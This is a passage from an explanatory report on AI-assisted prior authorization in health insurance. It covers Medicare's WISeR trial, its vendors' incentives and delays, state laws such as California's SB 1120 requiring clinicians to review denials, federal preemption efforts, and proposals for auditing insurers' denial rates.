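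Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. The company could add to the scorecard how many records they opened, how often they overruled the software, and how many deliberately planted errors they caught.

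## Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorization. On January 1, 2026, CMS began testing it for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to last until the end of 2031. In each state, a technology company uses AI to help review requests. The rules require a clinician to review a request before the company refuses it, a step that patients accuse Cigna and UnitedHealth of skipping.

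WISeR uses Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Technical problems delayed the start to January 15.

The trial's 13 services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and skin substitutes for wounds. Bair (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that CMS chose services that have public coverage criteria, are usually elective, and were the subject of earlier reports of fraud or waste. CMS may not keep to those limits. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the trial, found a 2025 planning document that lists cancer treatment, air ambulances, and drugs without public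 coverage criteria as possible additions.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a pain clinic in Texas wants to give a Medicare patient a steroid injection in the spine. The steps below follow CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026).

| Step | Who or what acts | Record |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic sends the request and medical records to Cohere, directly or through Medicare's regional contractor | Clinic staff | The request and its documents |
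| Cohere checks that the patient, clinic and service belong in the trial | Software can do this | A dismissal with a reason, if they don't |
| Cohere compares the records with Medicare's criteria | Software and clinicians | Documents supporting the decision |
| Cohere refuses the request | A clinician must first review it | A letter with a detailed explanation |
| Medicare's claims system creates a tracking number, which can take 24 to 36 hours | Software | A number linking the request to any later claim |
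| The clinic tries again, and can ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise | A clinician, if the clinic asks for the conversation | A new decision |

Cohere should normally decide within three days, or within two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. An approval is valid for 120 days. The clinic can resubmit a refused request as often as it likes.

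The guide tells vendors to use both technology and clinicians, but it explicitly requires a clinician's review only for refusals. It also allows vendors to refuse requests that contain technical errors. Virtix Health tells doctors that its technology does not refuse requests and that clinicians review every refusal.

Prior authorization is formally optional. If the clinic gives the injection without requesting it, the regional contractor holds the claim, and Cohere requests the medical records. The clinic has 45 days to send them, and Cohere then has three days to decide. In these cases, Cohere must send the contractor a log of its medical review.

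If Cohere has already refused the request, the clinic can still give the injection and bill Medicare. The contractor will then deny the claim without another review, and that denial can be appealed through Medicare's ordinary process. This means the clinic has to provide the treatment and risk not being paid before anyone can appeal, so a patient who goes without the injection has no denied claim to appeal.

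The guide requires vendors to keep the documents that support a decision and share them in an appeal. It has no instruction to record the software's version, its score, or whether the software recommended refusal before the clinician saw the case. Without those details, an auditor could tell that a clinician reviewed a refusal, but not how much the software influenced it.

### What a refusal pays

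CMS normally pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, as Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports. WISeR vendors instead earn a share of the spending they avert, much as EviCore does under its risk contracts. An approval earns them nothing. For each refused request that qualifies, the formula is:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

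The benchmark is roughly what Medicare has recently paid in that state for an average visit that includes the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the trial. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on the vendor's quality score.

If the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 4 percent, a vendor earns $240 per refusal at the highest multiplier and $216 at the lowest. EFF objects that the quality adjustment, which CMS presents as a safeguard, cuts payments by only 5 to 10 percent. A vendor with the worst score could make up the loss by issuing about 11 percent more refusals that are not overturned.

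A vendor loses its payment for a refusal if it approves the request on resubmission within 120 days or if someone wins an appeal, and CMS recovers any money it has already paid. The vendor also gets nothing extra for reviewing a resubmission, so it has a reason to approve a valid request the first time if the clinic is likely to persist. That reason disappears if the clinic is likely to give up, because an uncontested refusal earns the vendor the same $240 whether or not the patient qualified for the treatment.

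The formula does not subtract the cost of any care the patient receives instead. If a refused injection led to an expensive operation, the vendor would keep its payment. CMS plans to include patients' use of alternative services in the quality measures, according to Bair, but those measures can only change the multiplier.

### Delays in the first months

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026, KFF Health News) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma who had been driving two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an injection in his spine. In February, he arrived and learned that he now needed approval, so he had to return about a month later. The two trips took 10 hours of driving. The clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone.

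Tahir reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape. Ohio doctors who answered a feedback survey about Innovaccer described patients crying in pain while they waited. One respondent reported waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number. In the records EFF obtained, the longest delay was 83 days, for a request that went unanswered during that time.

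CMS wrote to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson describes the letters:

| Vendor | Date of letter | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | February 6 | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some 23 days old |
| Innovaccer | February 20 | Online portal still not working by an extended deadline |
| Zyter | February 27 | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix | March 17 | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and patterns of denials that CMS questioned |

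Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said it had joined about a month late and that the problems had not affected its clinical reviews. Doctors could have trouble getting paid even when their patients had been approved. In Arizona, Medicare denied some claims because the tracking number had not arrived, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

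The delays may have continued into spring. In an April survey of 16 hospitals by Washington's state hospital association, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive within about two weeks. The association's members bear the cost of the extra paperwork, so CMS's own timing data would be better evidence.

Tahir reports that CMS defends prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud, contain costs and protect patients from unsafe or unneeded care. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center running the trial, said Medicare should not pay for clinically inappropriate care and that some early variation was to be expected. A CMS spokesperson said that clinicians oversee all AI decisions and that poor performance leads to corrective action. The letters support the claim about corrective action, since CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments.

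Most of these failures involve portals, letters and tracking numbers, so they don't show whether the AI is accurate. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. If it did, Ohio's early approval rate doesn't show how many patients qualified.

### Did vendors refuse more than half of requests?

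In November, *Medicare Automated Denial Pilot Triggers High Rejections* (Yesil, 2026) reported an initial denial rate of 53 percent in Washington state. The article attributes its account to documents from the lawsuit but doesn't identify which document the figure comes from.

The closest official source is a March 30 status report, one of a series that Medicare's regional contractors sent to CMS. According to EFF, it contains decision data for two vendors and shows that Virtix, the Washington vendor, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. That supports a refusal rate above half among the requests Virtix had approved or refused, but not the exact figure of 53 percent. The rate also covers only one vendor, during the trial's most chaotic period.

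The number of refusals is less certain. EFF counts more than 20,000 by the two vendors in those three months. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) gives 5,944 for two vendors, based on the same release of records. Neither account explains the difference. KFF estimated that the trial would affect 207,500 people in its first year, or about 52,000 per quarter across all six states. More than 20,000 refusals by two vendors would therefore be surprisingly high, unless many patients had several requests or the count included resubmissions.

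The approval rate was higher in Texas, where Cohere approved about 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS, which cites Washington Post Intelligence. Cohere may have refused 38 percent of requests and later reversed 58 percent of those refusals, which would account for the 22-point increase. Or physicians may have approved the additional 22 percent during the required review, before Cohere had refused anything, in which case it refused only 16 percent. Georgetown CHIR places the physician's review after an "initial non-authorization", which fits the first reading better but doesn't rule out the second.

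Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 92 percent of requests at least in part in 2024. Those requests covered a wider range of services than WISeR, whose services CMS selected because it suspected overuse.

### How missing paperwork raises the refusal rate

Virtix Health warns on its paper request form that it will refuse incomplete or illegible handwritten requests. Suppose a vendor receives 1,000 requests, and 900 of the patients meet Medicare's criteria. Half of the requests lack a required document, whether or not the patient qualifies, and the reviewers never misjudge a complete file.

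| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 500 complete requests | 450 | 50 |
| 500 incomplete requests | 0 | 500 |
| First decisions, total | 450 | 550 |
| After every incomplete request is resubmitted in full | 900 | 100 |

The vendor initially refuses 550 of 1,000 requests (55 percent) and later reverses 450 of those refusals (82 percent). The reviewers make no mistake about coverage, but the 450 patients still have to wait for care they are entitled to. Clearer forms would help these patients more than better medical judgment would.

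A vendor's refusal rate also depends on how it classifies faulty requests. Under CMS's rules, vendors should dismiss a request that has an invalid patient number or is missing billing information. A dismissal is not a refusal and involves no judgment of medical necessity. If one vendor dismissed such requests and another refused them, their refusal rates would differ even if they made the same decisions on every complete request.

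A newer rule, in effect since July, lets doctors with a good approval record skip the process, which could raise refusal rates over time. CMS requires at least 10 requests and a 90 percent approval rate, but vendors can lower that percentage, and Virtix Health uses 80 percent, according to its *WISeR Model*. Suppose doctors with a 95 percent approval rate send 400 of 1,000 requests, and vendors refuse 30 percent of the other 600. The overall refusal rate is 20 percent. Once the first group is exempt, the rate rises to 30 percent, although no patient is more likely to be refused.

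### What Bair thinks the trial must demonstrate

Bair, of Wills Eye Hospital in Philadelphia, argues that savings alone would not justify AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare. Bair says the trial must also show that patients benefit, that they and their doctors can effectively contest decisions, and that the process does not worsen inequalities.

Bair is concerned about the data that vendors use to train their software. Past payments reflect which patients could reach a specialist and which clinics had staff who knew how to document a case. Software trained on those payments could again disadvantage patients without that access or support, even if Medicare's written criteria were neutral. Bair is also concerned that vendors may require patients to try other treatments first when neither Medicare's rules nor medical evidence supports it.

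Bair proposes three additions. The first is for every vendor to disclose whether its AI extracts information from records, sorts requests or recommends decisions. EFF notes that little is known about the systems, so outsiders can't yet tell which of these tasks each one performs.

The second is a "denial trace", a structured record of each refusal. It would list the Medicare rule and the specific criterion the request failed, any missing documents with examples of acceptable evidence, and any exceptions that apply to the patient. It would also show whether the reason was missing documentation, medical necessity or a required earlier treatment. The reviewing clinician would have to attest to the decision. CMS should back the attestation with a log of the documents opened, as Cigna could for its doctors' reviews.

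Third, Bair proposes measuring pain, mobility and quality of life, which billing data capture poorly, and how long doctors wait for payment. If payments are slow or unpredictable, a clinic may stop offering a service or ask patients for deposits. Patients would then lose access to care without any refusal appearing in the statistics.

The denial trace seems the most urgent of the three, because it would distinguish the paperwork refusals in the example above from judgments about coverage. It would also take fairly little extra work, since CMS already requires a detailed explanation in every refusal letter.

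### Figures needed to estimate error rates

In a June letter, House Democrats asked CMS for each state's response times and numbers of approvals, refusals and dismissals, along with appeal rates and the main reasons for dismissals (Rep. DelBene's office, 2026). Those figures would be useful but not enough to calculate an error rate.

| Figure | Made public so far | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
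| Decisions by vendor and service | Approval rates for Texas, totals for two vendors | How often each vendor refuses |
| Reason for each refusal | No totals | How many refusals concern paperwork |
| Results of resubmissions, and whether the clinic added documents | Possibly the Texas figures | How many refusals vendors reversed on the same evidence |
| Results of appeals | No totals | How many contested denials were wrong |
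| Independent review of randomly chosen decisions | No results | Rates of wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals |

Only the last row would give an error rate for all decisions. The released records include a guide that describes audits of the vendors, but EFF's inventory of them lists no audit results. Appeals will probably be a poor substitute, because they require a clinic to provide the treatment first.

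A random sample of about 385 refusals per vendor would be enough to estimate the share that were wrongful to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The auditors should classify each refusal in one of three ways: the original file met Medicare's criteria, the patient qualified but the file didn't prove it, or the patient did not qualify. Only the first is a mistake by the vendor. CMS would need a separate sample of approvals to find treatments that Medicare should not have paid for.

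WISeR may end before such an audit can be done. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have sent Congress the notice launching WISeR before it took effect. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding the trial, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The bill containing the funding ban stalled, and the temporary spending law that kept WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026, according to Hanson.

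## Laws that require a person to review denials

WISeR's rule that a clinician must review every refusal applies only to the vendors in that trial. A growing number of states have similar rules for private insurers. California was among the first to pass one, SB 1120, which the governor signed in September 2024.

### What SB 1120 requires

California already left denials for lack of medical necessity to clinicians. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) added that software may not deny, delay or modify care "based, in whole or in part, on medical necessity". Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

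Insurers may still use software in their reviews, but the software must base its output on the individual patient's history, circumstances and records, not solely on data about a group. A program would break this rule if it estimated how long a patient needed nursing care only from the average stay of similar patients. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so it would apply to a program as simple as PxDx whether or not that program counts as AI.

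State regulators can inspect the software for audits and compliance reviews. Insurers must describe in their written policies how they use and oversee the software, and must periodically review its results and revise it "to maximize accuracy and reliability". But the law does not define accuracy, set a maximum error rate or require insurers to publish what they find. It also does not list the records insurers must keep, such as scores, thresholds or the documents a reviewer opened, so inspectors may have few records to examine.

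A denial letter must explain the clinical reasons and describe the criteria used. The version sent to the doctor must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial.

### Three decisions under the law

Suppose a doctor requests a knee scan. Whether the law requires a clinician depends on the insurer's answer.

| Decision | Clinician required? | Basis in the text |
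|---|---|---|
| Software approves the scan because the records meet the criteria | Unclear | The ban on software covers denials, delays and modifications, but only clinicians may determine medical necessity |
| The insurer refuses the scan as medically unnecessary | Yes | Both rules apply |
| The insurer refuses the scan because the plan excludes its code | Apparently not | The rules cover reviews of medical necessity for "covered" services |

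Brown and Grimm (2025), lawyers at the firm ArentFox Schiff, write in *Healthcare AI 2025* that a clinician must decide any question of medical necessity, even when the answer is an approval. The more permissive reading, under which approvals don't need a clinician, seems better. The sentence that reserves medical necessity for clinicians refers back to a rule that restricts only denials and modifications, and another part of the law implies that ordinary plan staff can approve requests. The law also regulates how software reaches "its determination", which would be odd if software could never make one.

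The California Department of Insurance's guidance on the law, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), restates both rules but does not settle the question. An insurer that automates approvals in California therefore takes some legal risk.

The third case matters most for a system like Optum's, which checks whether a plan covers a code. KFF notes that most state laws on AI in coverage reviews concern medical necessity and may not apply when an insurer refuses care that the plan excludes. Denials based on a plain exclusion usually don't qualify for external review either, so both safeguards could miss a wrong answer from the software.

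The line between an exclusion and a medical judgment isn't always clear. For example, a plan might exclude cosmetic eyelid surgery but cover the operation when a drooping lid blocks the patient's vision. If both operations have the same code and software refuses every request with that code, it in effect treats them all as cosmetic. A patient could argue that the refusal rests partly on medical necessity and that SB 1120 therefore required a clinician.

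### How other states word the rule

Several states have since passed their own laws. The table is based on National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) and, for Texas, on a summary by the American Medical Association.

| State | Rule for denials based on medical necessity |
|---|---|
| Texas | Software may not make a denial "wholly or partly" |
| Iowa | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade |
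| Washington | A clinician must review the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Georgia, from January 2027 | A clinician must take part in the review, and AI may not override that person's judgment |
| Utah, from January 2027 | The reviewer must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

The differences matter when software recommends a denial and a doctor agrees after a quick look at the file. Iowa's law probably allows this, because the recommendation was not the only basis for the denial. In Texas, a patient could argue that the software partly made the decision. In Utah, whether the denial is legal would depend on whether the doctor formed their own opinion, which is hard to prove from a signature.

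A bill still pending in Oklahoma in July is weaker. It would require a qualified person to review each decision but would not stop that person from relying on the AI's output, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*.

Regulators have also acted without new laws. KFF reports that by April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The bulletin states that existing insurance law applies to decisions made with AI, and that regulators may ask insurers for the results of tests and audits.

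### Plans that state law cannot reach

Two Californians with cards from the same insurer can have different rights, depending on how their employers fund coverage. SB 1120 applies when an employer buys insurance. When an employer pays for care itself and hires the insurer only to run the plan, a federal law called ERISA generally exempts the plan from state insurance rules. Most workers with job-based coverage are in plans of this second kind.

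ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means when AI is involved. KFF describes an earlier case in which the department accused a large plan administrator of using automation to deny claims in bulk without judging the medical necessity of each one. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients.

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage displace most state insurance law. Since 2023, CMS has barred Medicare Advantage insurers from deciding medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review every denial based on medical necessity. In Medicaid plans run by private insurers, "an individual" with suitable expertise must make any decision to deny care, but the rules don't mention AI.

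### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also required the Commerce Department to evaluate such laws by March 2026, but the department had not published the results by mid-2026, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's general AI act.

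Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these steps is a statute. SB 1120 and its counterparts remain in place. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would restrict state rules for companies that develop AI but keep state rules for companies that use it. That should protect laws like SB 1120, which regulate insurers as users. In November, one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed going further by preserving any state law more protective than the federal one.

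The dispute has so far centered on Colorado's general AI act. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the act in April, and in May the state replaced the act with a narrower version that exempts health insurers from most of its requirements. A separate Colorado law on insurers' use of AI takes effect in January 2027.

### Why refusals need a person

Apart from the doubt about approvals in California, these laws let software approve a request but allow only a person to deny it. The main reason is that a wrongful denial can do irreversible harm. Ziegler's *AI-Generated Denials* recounts the case of Carol Clemens, a plaintiff in the nH Predict lawsuit. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for her nursing facility ten days after she arrived, when she could not eat solid food or walk without help. It rejected her appeal within a day. She went home, fell three days later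 and had a severe brain bleed.

Requiring a person to review denials but not approvals also fits the rule that thresholds should reflect the harm errors do. Under that rule, a denial needs a higher threshold than an approval if a wrongful denial does more harm than a wrongful approval. Because insurers approve most requests, automating only approvals can still remove much of the work.

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1120, gave a simpler reason in a statement published by the California State Senate. He said that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's needs and "should not be the final say" on the patient's care. But if the permissive reading of the law is right, an algorithm can still make the final decision to approve care. The rule therefore makes more sense as protection against wrongful denials than as a principle about who should decide.

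### Three objections

The first objection is that these laws do not control which requests a person reviews. Former EviCore employees described the company raising its threshold so that software sent more requests to review and more were denied. A company that did this would still comply with any law that only requires a clinician to sign denials. SB 1120's ban on software that "delays" care might apply, since patients wait longer when their requests go to review than when the software approves them. But the law gives the insurer up to five business days for an ordinary decision, and the regulator's guidance does not cover thresholds.

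Maryland has a more promising approach. According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, insurers there have had to report their denials every quarter since June 2026, and the state insurance commissioner can investigate significant increases. A changed threshold could cause such an increase, but the commissioner would need the insurer's internal records to identify the cause.

A second problem is that an insurer can meet the requirement with only a signature, as the dispute over PxDx illustrates. California and Washington try to prevent this by listing what the clinician must consider, and Utah by requiring independent judgment. These rules are better than a bare requirement for human review, but a regulator still can't tell whether an insurer obeys them without evidence such as logs of opened documents or tests with planted errors.

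In a related criticism, Ziegler argues that the Medicare Advantage rules put too much weight on procedure before a decision and too little on enforcement. Ziegler wants CMS to collect and publish more data on denials, require more specific denial letters and help patients appeal.

Finally, the laws do little about wrongful approvals. California's periodic accuracy reviews should include them, but no clinician has to check any particular approval. This is the weakest of the three objections, because an insurer that pays claims with its own money already has a reason to look for wrongful approvals. An insurer has less reason to look when it only administers an employer's plan and the employer pays the claims.

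### The insurers' case and the 2025 pledge

Insurers argue that automation gets patients an answer sooner. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93 percent of authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). If software can recognize requests that clearly qualify, those patients don't have to wait, and reviewers have more time for difficult ones.

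In June 2025, dozens of insurers signed a voluntary pledge to improve prior authorization. They promised to require it for fewer services, to answer more requests immediately by 2027, and to explain denials more clearly. When a patient changes insurers during treatment, the new insurer is to honor existing authorizations for 90 days, according to AJMC, a medical journal. Many insurers also promised that medical professionals would review denials made for clinical reasons. This is roughly what the state laws require, and it extends to plans the states can't regulate, but patients have no obvious way to enforce the pledge.

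*Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that some insurers no longer intend to carry out every part of the pledge. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says its members have eliminated 6.5 million authorizations, a reduction of 11 percent, which implies a starting total of about 59 million. Medicare Advantage insurers alone made nearly 53 million decisions in 2024, so it is unclear which plans and services AHIP counted. Representative Greg Murphy, a Republican and a physician who appeared at the pledge's launch, now says the pledge has "no teeth".

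Getting answers faster also doesn't show that they are right. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, told Stanford Health Policy that insurers complain of being vilified but have not shared the information that would support their claims about AI.

### What Mello and colleagues propose

In January 2026, Mello and three colleagues published an article in *Health Affairs* on how insurers should govern their own use of AI. They agree with insurers that software should approve clearly allowable requests. They worry about the "toothless human-in-the-loop", a reviewer who has too little time or is under pressure to follow the software.

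Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, summarize their recommendations:

- Insurers should vet each tool before adopting it and monitor it afterward, with the most scrutiny for tools that could wrongly suggest a request is not approvable.
- Monitoring should cover bias, invented output and outdated coverage policies as well as speed and approval rates.
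- Staff should learn the tools' common errors.
- Insurers should attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional judges complex requests without an AI summary or a recommended denial.
- Regulators should require insurers to disclose which tools they used, how they applied them and what the results were.

Mello and colleagues mention one insurer with 1,000 AI tools, which they consider too many to oversee meaningfully. They also report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI.

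The ban on summaries is the most demanding proposal and goes well beyond the state laws. A summary can leave out the one note that supports the patient, and the reviewer would have no reason to look for it. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, misleading predictions made clinicians less accurate, which supports the concern. But the ban would also rule out useful tools, such as a checker that quotes the exact passage behind each finding. It might be enough to show reviewers the software's findings only after they have recorded their own answer. Under either rule, regulators would have to check the attestations against the software's logs.

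### The first published denial rates

The CMS rule that requires many insurers to give a specific reason for refusing an authorization also requires them to publish figures on their authorization decisions each year. It applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and HealthCare.gov plans but excludes prescription drugs. Insurers must list the services that need authorization and report the shares of requests they approved, denied, and approved after an appeal, along with their average and median response times. They had to post the first figures, for 2025, by March 31, 2026.

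In August, KFF published an analysis of 14 large insurers with about 71 million members. These are the shares of non-urgent requests that they denied:

| Market | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 5% (Elevance) | 17% (UnitedHealth Group) |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 2% (L.A. Care) | 23% (Independence Health Group) |
| HealthCare.gov | 18% | 3% (GuideWell) | 25% (Centene) |

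A denial rate depends heavily on which services need authorization, so Centene's reviewers are not necessarily eight times as strict as GuideWell's. Two insurers with the same number of members and equally strict reviewers could have different denial rates if one requires authorization for many routine services and the other for only a few.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
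| Requests | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Denials | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Denial rate | 5% | 20% | 8% |

Insurer B's rate is four times as high, but members of both plans are equally likely to have a request denied. In earlier Medicare Advantage data, KFF similarly found that insurers with more requests per member denied a smaller share of them, so the number of denials per member was about the same.

The example also shows that weighting insurers' denial rates by membership can distort the average. KFF weighted them this way because insurers don't have to publish how many requests they received. For insurers A and B, this gives an average of 12.5 percent, although they denied only 8 percent of all requests. The weighting may help explain why the Medicare Advantage average is 12 percent for 2025, while KFF's figure for 2024, based on actual counts, was 7.7 percent (AHA, *MA insurers made 53 million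 prior authorization determinations in 2024*, 2026). The two figures are therefore poor evidence that insurers became stricter.

Even one company's figures can be hard to reconcile. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* reports that UnitedHealthcare's website gave an approval rate of 95 percent for Medicare Advantage, but KFF's August analysis found that UnitedHealthcare's parent company denied 17 percent of non-urgent requests in that market. Different weighting could account for part of the gap.

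None of these rates measures accuracy, because the table would be the same whether all 100 denials in the example were correct or all were wrongful. The appeal figures don't establish accuracy either, since few patients appeal. In Medicare Advantage, Kaiser Permanente reversed 40 percent of its appealed denials and Centene reversed more than 90 percent. An insurer that reports no reversals doesn't have to say whether anyone appealed.

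The figures also contain nothing about AI. Washington will require insurers to report the percentage of denials that AI "aided", and a bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Washington's percentage will depend on what counts as aid. If software approves some requests and sends the rest to reviewers, an insurer could report that AI aided none of its denials, even though the software determined which requests were reviewed by a person. If software summarizes every file, the figure could be 100 percent, even if reviewers ignore the summaries. Reports would be more informative if they included how many requests the software approved alone, how many denials it proposed, and how often reviewers rejected those proposals.

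CMS has proposed requiring insurers to publish the number of requests as well as percentages, but not to break them down by type of service. Massachusetts has already collected figures for each type of service from the insurers it regulates. It then banned prior authorization for a range of in-network services, including some that insurers had nearly always approved, such as physical therapy and scans for cancer patients.
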